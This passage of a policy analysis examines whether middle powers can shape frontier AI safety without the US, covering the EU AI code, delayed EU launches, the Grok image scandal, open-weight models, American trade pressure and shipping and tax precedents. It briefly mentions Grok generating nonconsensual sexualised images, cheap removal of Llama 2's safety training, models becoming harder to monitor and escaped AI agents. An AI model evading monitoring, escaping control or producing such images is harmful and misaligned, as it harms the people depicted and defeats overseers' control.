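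The manipulation row is the most useful for separating the two influences. On 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the code appeared and a week before California's governor signed SB 53, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers in its own framework, which applies to its models generally, not only to those it sells in Europe. This is probably the best sign so far that the code affected a lab's worldwide practice, but Google had studied manipulation for years and attributed the addition to that research.

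In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. By signing the code that summer, it committed to assessing manipulation again, at least for models it offers in Europe. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that two days before enforcement began, the company explained how its safety work fits the code. Such an explanation can show that existing practices meet the code without showing that the code caused them.

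xAI published its risk framework on 20 August 2025, about three weeks after it agreed to the safety chapter. It had already promised governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 that it would produce one, and had missed its own deadline in May 2025. European law may have been what finally made it finish, though the company never said so.

The European Commission may soon learn more. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and security afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers include dates, officials could tell whether a lab changed its practices before or after a European duty applied, though they would still depend on the lab's honesty. In an open letter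 to EU leaders, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the means to check claims about test results and computing use.

Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the code has had little time to affect older products.

### Products held back from Europe

Labs have often responded to European law by waiting. The table shows some of the better-known cases.

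| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 16 weeks | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude website | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 10 months | Not stated |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | Data protection |
| Llama 3.2 vision models (Meta) | 25 September 2024 | Withheld by licence | – | "Unpredictable" regulation, according to Meta |
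| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 12 weeks | Not stated |

Google postponed Bard's EU launch after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information. The regulator gained clearer privacy notices and more control for users before the launch went ahead. Americans did not have to wait for these changes to use Bard. Apple's restrictions varied by device even within the EU. It kept its AI features off iPhones there because of the Digital Markets Act, but people could already use them in American English on a Mac, which that law did not cover in the same way.

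Delays therefore support Christoph more than Iradukunda. They also cost labs less than exclusion would, because labs can use the first months in other markets to fix faults and still collect European revenue later. None of these cases tests the safety rules for frontier models, because all the products came out before those duties began in August 2025 and the known disputes were about personal data or competition.

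Some privacy cases affected users outside the regulator's country. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI added an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. Three days before the return, it also gave users worldwide a way to turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training. OpenAI may have already planned that feature, but the timing suggests that the Italian order at least sped up its release.

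In August 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, X agreed not to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, on public posts it had collected from European users between May and the start of August. If xAI trains one Grok for everyone, Americans also get a model trained without those posts. Iradukunda describes this mechanism, but removing some Europeans' posts does not make a model noticeably safer.

### The Grok case

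The closest thing to a natural experiment began in late December 2025. X, xAI's social network, had made it easy to ask Grok to edit photographs that other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

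| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to report on its response; French ministers referred images to prosecutors | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users; the separate Grok app stayed open |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
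| 12 January | Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation into X | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Stopped Grok on X from editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users; blocked the creation of such images only where they are illegal |
| 15–16 January | Canada widened a privacy investigation; the Philippines blocked Grok; Japan began an inquiry | |
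| 21 January–1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restored access | Promised further safeguards |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act | |
| 3 February | French prosecutors searched X's Paris office; Britain's privacy regulator opened an investigation | |

Within two weeks of the first official demands, xAI had restricted a feature for everyone. Regulators did this without a treaty or a shared law. They could act quickly because most of them already had laws against child abuse material or intimate images made without consent, and no minister wanted to defend the pictures. A coalition that demanded a test for biological weapons would have neither advantage.

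On 14 January, xAI barred all users of Grok on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It restricted the generation of new images of real people in underwear or swimwear only where such images were illegal. xAI could therefore apply restrictions by country, and chose to do so when it was expressly responding to national law. The company announced restrictions on what users could do and did not mention retraining the model.

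Grok could still produce sexualised images afterwards. Reuters journalists asked it to sexualise photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured had not agreed. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. Rival chatbots refused the same kinds of request. Their developers had apparently set stricter limits before Indonesia blocked them, which suggests that company policy and fear of scandal explain more of the difference than foreign law does.

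The middle powers' influence is also hard to separate from events in the United States. California's attorney general announced his investigation on the same day as the global restriction. On 9 January three American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, which would have threatened xAI's business far more than losing Malaysia. The company also faced bad publicity at home. The blocks in Asia and Ofcom's investigation may have forced xAI to act, but the order of events fits these American explanations equally well. The paywall of 9 January came before any country had blocked Grok.

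The case is modestly encouraging for a coalition, because regulators acting in parallel may have obtained a worldwide change to a product in days. But nobody has shown that they changed the model. The EU's new ban on systems that make such images may not force companies to change their models, if they can comply with a filter that works better than Grok's did.

### Chinese labs and models anyone can download

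A lab loses control of its model once it publishes the weights, as many Chinese labs do. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Microsoft began offering R1 on its cloud service on 29 January, the day before Italy ordered its block on DeepSeek's chatbot. Copies remained free to download after the order, which affected where DeepSeek could send Italians' data but didn't change R1's capabilities.

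When a developer publishes a model's weights, everybody downloads the same file, so removing dangerous knowledge before publication would remove it for users everywhere. China requires chatbots to respect its censorship, and DeepSeek did not make a separate version of R1 for foreign users. R1 gave them evasive or official answers about subjects such as Taiwan even when they ran it on their own machines. But users can retrain published weights without the developer's help, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

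That freedom is a problem for safety rules. Lermen and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 models for under $200, using one graphics processor. Refusals that the developer adds at the end of training will not stop a determined criminal for long. Data filtering of the kind O'Brien and colleagues tried should last better, but a coalition would have to persuade the developer to use it before publication, because a published model cannot be recalled.

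Developers outside Europe have little reason to comply with European rules if they earn nothing there. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that providers of open models declare their own compliance, that regulators cannot verify it, and that offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU. This is too pessimistic about companies with other European business to protect. Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models, also sells cloud services from data centres in Germany and Britain. Regulators can also press the hosting sites, cloud companies and banks that offer or use a model. This would keep a dangerous model out of most ordinary products, but a criminal who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

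Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 shows how a developer can try to restrict even an open model by region. The licence did not allow people and companies based in the EU to use the vision models directly, although they could still use products that others had built on them. Nothing stopped someone in the EU from obtaining a copy anyway, so the restriction only affected those who chose to comply.

The same permanence makes open models useful to a coalition. Washington can make an American lab cut off foreign customers, but neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model already running in a Canadian data centre. Many institutions could obtain the hardware. R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A ministry could keep such a server ready and move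 essential work to it if an American company withdrew. The model would be less capable than the best American one and would fall further behind if Chinese labs stopped publishing new models.

If such a model failed the coalition's safety test, it might be sensible to let hospitals and ministries run it under supervision but keep it out of products for the general public. This would be a compromise between exempting the model and losing the fallback. Neither this compromise nor a complete ban would address copies in private hands.

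### What would settle the dispute

The evidence so far comes mostly from privacy disputes, sexual images and company documents. A decisive case would involve a duty that middle powers impose and American law does not, such as the code's requirement for outside evaluation or its assessment of manipulation. Suppose a lab plans to launch a model worldwide on 1 March, and in February an evaluator hired to comply with the code finds that the model is very good at manipulating people. If the lab postpones the American launch as well and retrains the model, a European rule will have protected Americans. If it launches in the United States on schedule and in Europe in May with an extra filter, Christoph will have been right even about frontier models.

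Regulators or researchers would also have to find out why the lab acted. The Commission can request documents, and it could ask whether customers in Europe and America receive the same weights and when the lab switched on each safeguard. Outside researchers could send identical requests from Paris, Seoul and Dallas. Consistent differences in the answers would point to local safeguards, but identical answers would not show which jurisdiction's rule had produced them. One case could be a coincidence, so the argument for a worldwide effect would be much stronger if several labs changed a model after the same duty took effect and a lab not covered by it made no such change.

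## Whether members hold out against American pressure

A European or Korean legal obligation on AI labs can change what Americans use only if the EU or South Korea keeps it in force. The US government can prevent that without defeating the whole coalition, by threatening one member with tariffs or quietly offering it better terms than the others get. Once that member leaves, the remaining governments will wonder whether their own rules are still worth defending.

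### Why the first to leave gains most

Suppose Canada and Japan both require labs to pass a safety test, and labs will comply only if both countries insist. The table gives invented scores for how each country fares compared with having no rule and no dispute. Canada's score comes first.

| | Japan keeps the rule | Japan drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canada keeps the rule | 3, 3 | −3, 4 |
| Canada drops the rule | 4, −3 | 0, 0 |

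If Canada and Japan both keep the rule, each gains 5 points from safer models and loses 2 to American tariffs, for a net gain of 3. If only Canada drops it, the United States gives Canada a trade deal worth 4 points. Labs then ignore the Japanese test, and Japan loses 3 points to tariffs without getting safer models. If both drop the rule, both score zero, because the United States no longer has a reason to offer either of them a trade deal.

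Canada does better by leaving the coalition, whether or not Japan stays. It scores 4 instead of 3 if Japan stays, and 0 instead of −3 if Japan leaves. Japan can make the same calculation, so both leave and score 0, although each would have scored 3 if both had stayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Compensation can solve the problem if Washington has made its offer only to Canada. Japan could give Canada 1.5 points to stay, leaving Canada with 4.5 and Japan with 1.5. Both would be better off than if Canada left. But if Washington makes the same offer to both, each will want more than 4 points to stay, and they have only 6 to share.

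A promise by members to retaliate together would make tariffs more expensive for the United States. If Washington then decided not to impose them, staying would be worth the full 5 points, and members would have no reason to accept the offer of 4. But Washington would have to believe the promise, and counter-tariffs also hurt the country that imposes them.

Members can also make their rules harder to repeal. If the lost parliamentary time and voter anger took 2 points off the Canadian government's payoff from leaving, that payoff would fall to 2. EU law is already hard to repeal, because doing so requires a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and most member governments. But a government can stop enforcing a law without repealing it. Canada would also still leave if it expected Japan to, because leaving would then be worth −2 and staying −3. Members therefore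 need confidence in one another as well as laws that are hard to repeal.

If the choice comes up every year, however, a country that leaves collects 4 points once and then nothing, because the other country soon leaves too, while a country that stays collects 3 points a year. Staying is better unless the government values next year's points at less than a quarter of this year's, as a minister facing an election might. The reward for leaving is worth 4 points only if Washington keeps its promise. If a broken promise would leave Canada with nothing, Canada should stay whenever it puts the chance of getting the reward below 75%.

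### Digital rules under trade pressure

No middle power appears to have faced an explicit tariff threat over a safety rule for frontier models. The closest evidence comes from disputes over digital taxes and online platform laws. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against any country whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies. The table shows how some of the disputed rules have fared.

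| Jurisdiction | Rule | American pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6% tax on online advertising | Tariff threats during trade talks, early 2025 | Dropped from 1 April 2025 |
| Canada | 3% digital services tax | Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 | Dropped two days later |
| Brazil | Court rulings that make platforms liable for some users' posts | 50% tariff announced and trade investigation opened, July 2025 | Kept |
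| European Union | Possible fees on companies that send large amounts of internet traffic | Trade deal, August 2025 | Dropped |
| Malaysia | Payments by platforms and cloud companies into a national fund | Trade deal, October 2025 | Waived for American companies |
| South Korea | Bill on competition between online platforms | Trade deal, November 2025 | Stalled |
| Japan | Law on competition in smartphone software | American criticism | Kept; in full effect from 18 December 2025 |
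| European Union | Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act | Tariff threats; visa bans and threats against named European companies, December 2025 | Kept |
| United Kingdom | 2% digital services tax | Tariff threats, 2025 and 2026 | Kept so far |

Governments gave up taxes and fees more readily than laws about how companies behave, though Britain kept its tax. The sample is small and uneven, but it suggests that a levy on labs for untested models would be hard to keep, because Washington would probably treat it as another digital tax. A requirement to run a test and hand over the results looks more like the laws that survived.

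The countries also differ in how much the United States could hurt them. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports there, while Brazil sends about an eighth. Brazil kept its court rulings and in September 2025 passed a new law to protect children online. Two months later, when food prices were a concern for American voters, Trump lifted the extra tariff on Brazilian coffee and beef, even though Brazil had not relaxed its digital rules.

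Countries that gave way got little relief from American pressure. India abolished its digital tax in April 2025 and faced a 50% American tariff by the end of August. The American tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement rose to 35% a month after Canada gave up its own digital tax. Washington cited other grievances, including India's purchases of Russian oil and the smuggling of fentanyl from Canada, so neither country can say that the United States broke a promise about digital taxes. Still, a government deciding whether to leave a coalition would have good reason to doubt that leaving would bring the relief the United States offered.

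Some of the American pressure now comes from agreements that the middle powers have signed. In November 2025 South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. Its AI Framework Act took effect on schedule two months later. The promise does not forbid a safety test that applies to every lab, but Washington could call a rule that covered only the largest models discriminatory, because it would mostly affect American companies. Even after the agreement, Trump said in January 2026 that he would raise the tariff on Korean goods from 15% to 25% because South Korea's parliament had not approved the deal.

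Japan conceded less. Its trade deal with the United States was mainly about tariffs and investment. In a separate, non-binding memorandum of October 2025, the two governments agreed to promote AI policies that favour innovation. Japan had imposed no obligations on model developers that it could give up.

The clause that should most worry anyone planning a coalition is in Malaysia's agreement, which requires Malaysia to consult the United States before making a digital trade agreement with another country that would endanger essential American interests. A pact to recognise each other's AI tests might well fall under this clause. American officials could then start pressuring a wavering member before the coalition had a text, though the clause doesn't give Washington a veto.

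The EU faced heavier American pressure than anyone else but kept its two big platform laws. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Within three weeks, the US trade representative's office had named European companies it might restrict in return, including Mistral, and the State Department had barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton from the United States. The EU held out less well on the AI Act, whose high-risk rules it delayed, though the delay also had supporters inside Europe.

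American companies help choose the targets of US pressure. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank in Ottawa, ten technology lobby groups have filed 260 complaints with US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada, the EU and Brazil are among the most frequent subjects. The most common complaints are about limits on moving data across borders, followed by digital taxes and cloud regulation, so frontier safety does not seem to be the industry's main worry. The think tank sees a strategy of using bilateral pressure to dismantle rules one country at a time. But it blames the failure of Canada's AI bill on years of controversy over a consultation that industry dominated, and does not mention a threat from Washington.

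The legal basis for tariffs has also become less secure. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers Trump had used for many of his 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. He can still impose tariffs after a formal trade investigation like the one on Brazil, but that takes longer and gives the target time to find allies.

### Britain under Burnham

Britain has kept its digital tax but delayed its AI bill. In March 2025, the chair of the House of Commons technology committee, Chi Onwurah, warned that the government might be delaying the legislation to please the Trump camp (Jackson, 2025, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*). The bill would have legally bound labs to their voluntary promises to submit models for testing. That September, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on technology. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons noted that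 it left out the emphasis on regulation and safety checks in Britain's own AI plan, but added that Britain had so far resisted pressure to scrap its digital tax.

The memorandum was part of the Tech Prosperity Deal, which came with £31 billion of promised investment from American companies. Kirkwood (2026) recounts in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the deal broke down almost immediately over food standards, online safety and the digital tax. Talks restarted in February 2026, but by then or soon afterwards some of the investors had abandoned their pledges. Any British minister who had softened a rule to win that investment would have gained little from doing so.

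Andy Burnham suggested before he became prime minister in July 2026 that he would enforce technology rules more firmly than his predecessor. Days before he took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In August his government said it was willing to discuss the digital tax, which remains in force. Alencar (2026), in *Ed Davey calls for AI ‘pause’ as Burnham inks US-UK tech deal*, reported a new agreement in September, but five weeks later Kirkwood still described the Tech Prosperity Deal as partially revived.

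Ministers have given several reasons for not passing an AI law, some of them unrelated to the United States. In the autumn the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) sets out the argument that Britain has in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the power supply and data centres to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. These limits would not protect people in Britain from a model built in California.

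On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of frontier models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone, but did not say whether he expected the labs or the US government to withdraw it. The day before, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release.

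The government has also been seeking powers that are hard to reconcile with what Reynolds said. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them, and that detailed rules will follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion article, interprets the amendment as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A foreign lab could be covered as a critical supplier if, say, an energy company relied on its model. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers over model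 access among the gaps in British law.

The digital tax therefore counts as kept and the testing law as postponed. The government may have postponed the law because of American pressure, or because it wants investment and doubts it could write a good law. Only internal papers or a public change of position after a specific threat would show which explanation is right.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Reynolds's fear had a recent precedent. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had given a few organisations early access to Mythos, its most capable model, so that they could find security flaws before attackers did. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States among them. Anthropic then announced that it would extend access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries.

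On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited version that Anthropic sold to the public. Fable became unavailable to Americans too. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the administration appeared to have strong-armed the company. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and the administration also lifted the restriction on OpenAI.

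In June, Washington shut out hospitals, banks and security agencies in the regulators' own countries with one order to a company in San Francisco. It did not have to negotiate with any of the countries affected. Supporters of pooled markets imagine exclusion as a threat that regulators would make against a lab.

The order also applied to all foreign users, whatever their governments' rules. Japan, which puts no duties on model developers, lost access, as did the EU. Britain had been given access to Mythos before anyone else abroad, but it was not exempted. The administration acted for its own security reasons, not to punish anyone's AI law, so the episode is better evidence of what Washington can do than of what would provoke it.

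### Two readings of dependence

On one reading, the cut-off will make coalitions timid. A minister who lost access to the best models for 19 days will hesitate to support a law that might lead to another cut-off. Losing models that find software flaws would be worst during a cyberattack. After an attack on Britain's benefits department, Burnham told MPs in November that AI was at a "tipping point" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Reynolds argued a week later that Britain needs frontier models to deal with the risks they create.

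His argument leaves something out, which a simple inequality can show. A government worried about access should keep a rule when

**B > (r₁ − r₀) × L**

where B is the benefit of the rule, L is what the country would lose in a cut-off, r₁ is the chance of a cut-off if it keeps the rule, and r₀ is the chance if it doesn't. June showed that r₀ is above zero. Suppose a cut-off would cost Britain $20 billion, and that a testing law would raise the chance of one from 5% to 7%. The law's expected cost is then $400 million. A minister who forgot that Britain runs a 5% risk anyway would put it at $1.4 billion and might reject a law worth having. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a testing law would really add to the risk.

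Labs' release decisions give a rough idea of how much access depends on regulation. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that labs delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI-specific duties on model developers, so most of its delays must have had other causes, such as privacy law or a shortage of computing power. Under the EU's stricter regime, labs delayed or withheld a further four releases in every hundred. That is a real drawback, but a much smaller one than losing frontier models altogether. These figures are no guide to what Washington would do if the EU fined an American lab.

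On the other reading, dependence gives countries a reason to join forces, since being agreeable did not protect them. Reynolds said that controlling frontier AI was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He was arguing against a British law, but his point supports passing one together with Canada, Japan and the EU just as well. A cut-off aimed at all of them would also cost American labs far more revenue than one aimed at Britain alone, and the labs would complain to Washington.

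Events since June fit both readings. The September Call brought 20 countries together but produced no promises to legislate, and the summer's escaped AI agents probably did more to prompt it than the loss of Mythos did. Canada and Germany had formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance before the cut-off. Fear of losing access may produce a different coalition from the one regulators want. Countries that want secure access will buy computing power together, host data centres and fund their own models, but they have less reason to agree on a test that annoys their suppliers.

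### What members can do about it

The EU has the most developed defence. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or one of its members change a policy. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months. Member governments then have about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether it amounts to coercion. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, limits on trade in services or weaker protection for intellectual property. No single government can block the finding of coercion, which makes it harder for Washington to stop the process by winning over one member government.

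This law would help against a tariff meant to make the EU abandon the AI Act, because the EU could restrict the many services that American technology companies sell there. It would have been little use against the cut-off in June. Washington was not asking the EU to change anything, so the cut-off probably did not meet the law's definition of coercion, and it ended long before the Commission would have finished its examination. Countries outside the EU have no equivalent law, though this one allows the Commission to work with other countries facing the same coercion.

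The EU came closest to using its anti-coercion instrument in January 2026, after Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries, including Britain and Norway, because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. Several leaders called for the instrument, and the EU had a list of American goods worth €93 billion ready for retaliation. Trump withdrew the threat after four days. The threatened countries had not broken ranks, though a sharp fall in American share prices may also have contributed to his decision. Greenland's future also mattered much more to them than a model test would. In October 2025, by contrast, American threats split the majority behind a global carbon price for shipping.

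There is also a precedent for compensation. When China blocked Lithuanian goods in 2021 because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name, Taiwan set up a $200 million fund to invest in Lithuania. A coalition could create such a fund in advance. Members would pay into it in proportion to their GDP, and any member that faced tariffs over the shared rules could draw on it. The fund would not have to cover the whole loss, since Canada needed only slightly more than one point in the earlier table to prefer staying.

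Members could also adopt the Malaysian clause in reverse, each promising to consult the others before agreeing with Washington on anything that affected the shared test. A government could still leave, but the others would have warning and time to make it a better offer.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wants governments to make more use of existing laws on competition, consumer protection and public purchasing, and to enforce them collectively. These laws cover companies of every nationality, and governments can enforce them without first passing a bill that American lobbyists could oppose. However, they would not require labs to test their models for biological weapons risks, and the think tank notes that American companies are also attacking many of these laws.

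Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) drew on earlier cyber crises to argue that middle powers are stronger together, and Chatham House later urged Britain to help them coordinate. Cavanaugh and Singer regard the AI Security Institute and British makers of specialised chips and scientific models as things Britain can offer in return for access. If American agencies relied on the institute's tests, the American government would lose something by cutting Britain off.

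Burnham wants nations to agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain can reasonably start with something so broad when coordinating other countries. But it will find it harder to ask South Korea or Canada to defend a costly rule while its own business secretary says passing one would be counterproductive. Britain would be more persuasive if it offered to legislate on condition that, say, four other members did the same. That would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone and give each government some assurance that the others would follow.

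### The cases to watch

A clear test would be for the European Commission or the South Korean government to penalise an American lab for skipping a required risk assessment, and for the United States to explicitly threaten retaliation over the penalty. If the Commission collected the fine despite a threat to German cars, it would be hard to argue that no member can hold out. Defenders of coalitions would have to explain the EU's retreat if it quietly closed the case, since it has the largest market and the best legal protection of any member.

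Researchers could find out whether a coalition holds only if several governments adopted the same test and Washington made at least one of them a serious offer in exchange for abandoning it. They could then compare that government's response with those of Canada and India in 2025, when neither had partners to compensate it or retaliate on its behalf. They would also need to know what Washington had offered, and governments seldom publish such offers.

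What countries learned from a second cut-off would depend on who lost access. If Washington again withdrew models from everyone, they would learn only that their access is insecure. If it withdrew them from the EU soon after a European fine, but not from Japan or Britain, Reynolds would have been right about the danger, and every other member would know that it could lose access by keeping its own rule.

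## How coalitions without the United States have fared in other fields

On ships' emissions, company taxes, landmines and trade, governments have had to choose between a shared rule and good relations with Washington. In each case a large group of states went ahead, or tried to, after the United States had refused to join or pulled out. None of these groups made the American government accept a rule it had rejected, but some changed what American companies paid or what American forces did. Their records give some idea of what a coalition on AI could expect.

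### A carbon price for ships

The International Maritime Organization is the UN agency that regulates shipping. Its pollution rules are unusually easy to enforce, because a member's inspectors can detain a ship in port for breaking them, whatever flag it flies. In 2023 the members agreed to bring shipping's emissions, about 3% of the world's total, to net zero by around 2050.

Their plan, the Net-Zero Framework, would have set two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy, starting in 2028. Shipowners would have paid $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner fuels. The IMO approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). Formal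 adoption that October needed a two-thirds majority, according to Dialogue Earth. A repeat of the April vote would easily have provided it.

The US government tried to prevent that. In August four cabinet members announced their opposition in a *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, and by October officials were threatening to impose sanctions, port fees and visa restrictions on supporters and to bar their ships from American ports. European officials told E&E News that American officials had summoned negotiators to the embassy in London and warned that relatives could lose their visas (*US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said in an interview carried by SpaceDaily that he had never experienced an IMO meeting like it in his 28 years there.

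On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed delaying the decision by a year and won by 57 votes to 49. Lloyd's List counted 21 abstentions and eight absences. China, India and Panama had supported the framework in April but voted for the delay, and Japan abstained. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, also abstained, although other EU countries voted against the delay. Some governments may have wanted only more time to negotiate. But if countries had voted the same way on the framework itself, it would have received 46% of the votes, 22 votes short of two-thirds.

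The majority did not recover when the pressure eased. After talks in spring 2026, Dominica's delegate told Dialogue Earth that there had been less pressure from the United States and Saudi Arabia. But S&P Global reported that by then Panama, which registers more ships than almost any other country, had joined Liberia and Argentina in opposing the fund, and that Japan had suggested making payments to it voluntary. The members met again from 30 November to 4 December and did not vote on adoption. Dominguez explained that forcing a decision could make it harder to carry out later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

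They instead approved the outline of a weaker scheme, which would begin with a single limit and split it in two at an unspecified date. Companies that exceeded the limit could invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. They might earn a return on those investments, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Negotiators will take up a full text in April 2027, but even if they adopt it, ships would not have to comply until 2030. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States still opposes any compulsory charge and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme. Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for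 shipping emissions* (2026).

This is a discouraging precedent, since the framework's supporters included China and most middle powers, a stronger group than AI regulators are likely to assemble. But the EU already charges ships for carbon without the IMO. Since 2024, large ships calling at EU ports have had to pay for all of their emissions on voyages between those ports and half of their emissions on voyages to or from ports outside the EU. The charge applies to American owners too, but they can limit the cost by sending their cleanest ships to Europe and using the others elsewhere, much as a lab might sell a restricted model only in Europe.

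### The minimum tax and its American exemption

The global minimum tax had a better start, because the United States helped negotiate it. In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax wherever they operate. They wanted to stop companies from moving profits to countries with very low taxes, and to stop governments from cutting their rates to attract those companies.

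If one country doesn't collect the global minimum tax, others can. Suppose an American company earns €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside allowances for staff and equipment, the company owes a further €100 million to reach the 15% minimum. The country where it earned the profit may collect this first. If that country does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A tax haven that refuses to join therefore gives up revenue without saving the company anything. The United States could not protect its companies by staying out either, because participating countries where they operated could still collect the tax.

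President Trump objected to this and withdrew American support when he returned to office in January 2025. According to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*, he complained of "extraterritorial jurisdiction over American income". Congress then considered an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the backstop to American companies. It dropped the idea in June 2025 after the G7 agreed to exempt those companies from the two rules that reach profits earned abroad. The official reason for the exemption, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), was that the United States already taxed its multinationals' foreign profits adequately. The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the deal in January 2026.

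The exemption does not cover a country's own top-up tax on profits earned within its borders. American groups still owe these taxes and must file the reports, according to Grant Thornton. More than 65 countries had begun to apply the 2021 agreement by January, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). Ireland, where many large American companies book profits, received an extra €1 billion from multinationals in July, according to The Irish Times' *Multinationals paid additional €1bn in July* (2026). Its finance minister expects €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls.

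The exemption may still weaken the tax over time. A German company can owe tax at home on profits in a haven that charges less than 15%, while its American competitor is now exempt, so German companies have good reason to demand the same treatment. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) asks whether countries will compete through tax incentives instead of low rates. *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* (Milin and Georges) considers the deal flawed but better than abandoning the tax. The members will review the arrangement by 2029, according to Debevoise's *OECD Releases Pillar Two Guidance Introducing Side-by-Side Exemption for U.S. Multinationals* (2026).

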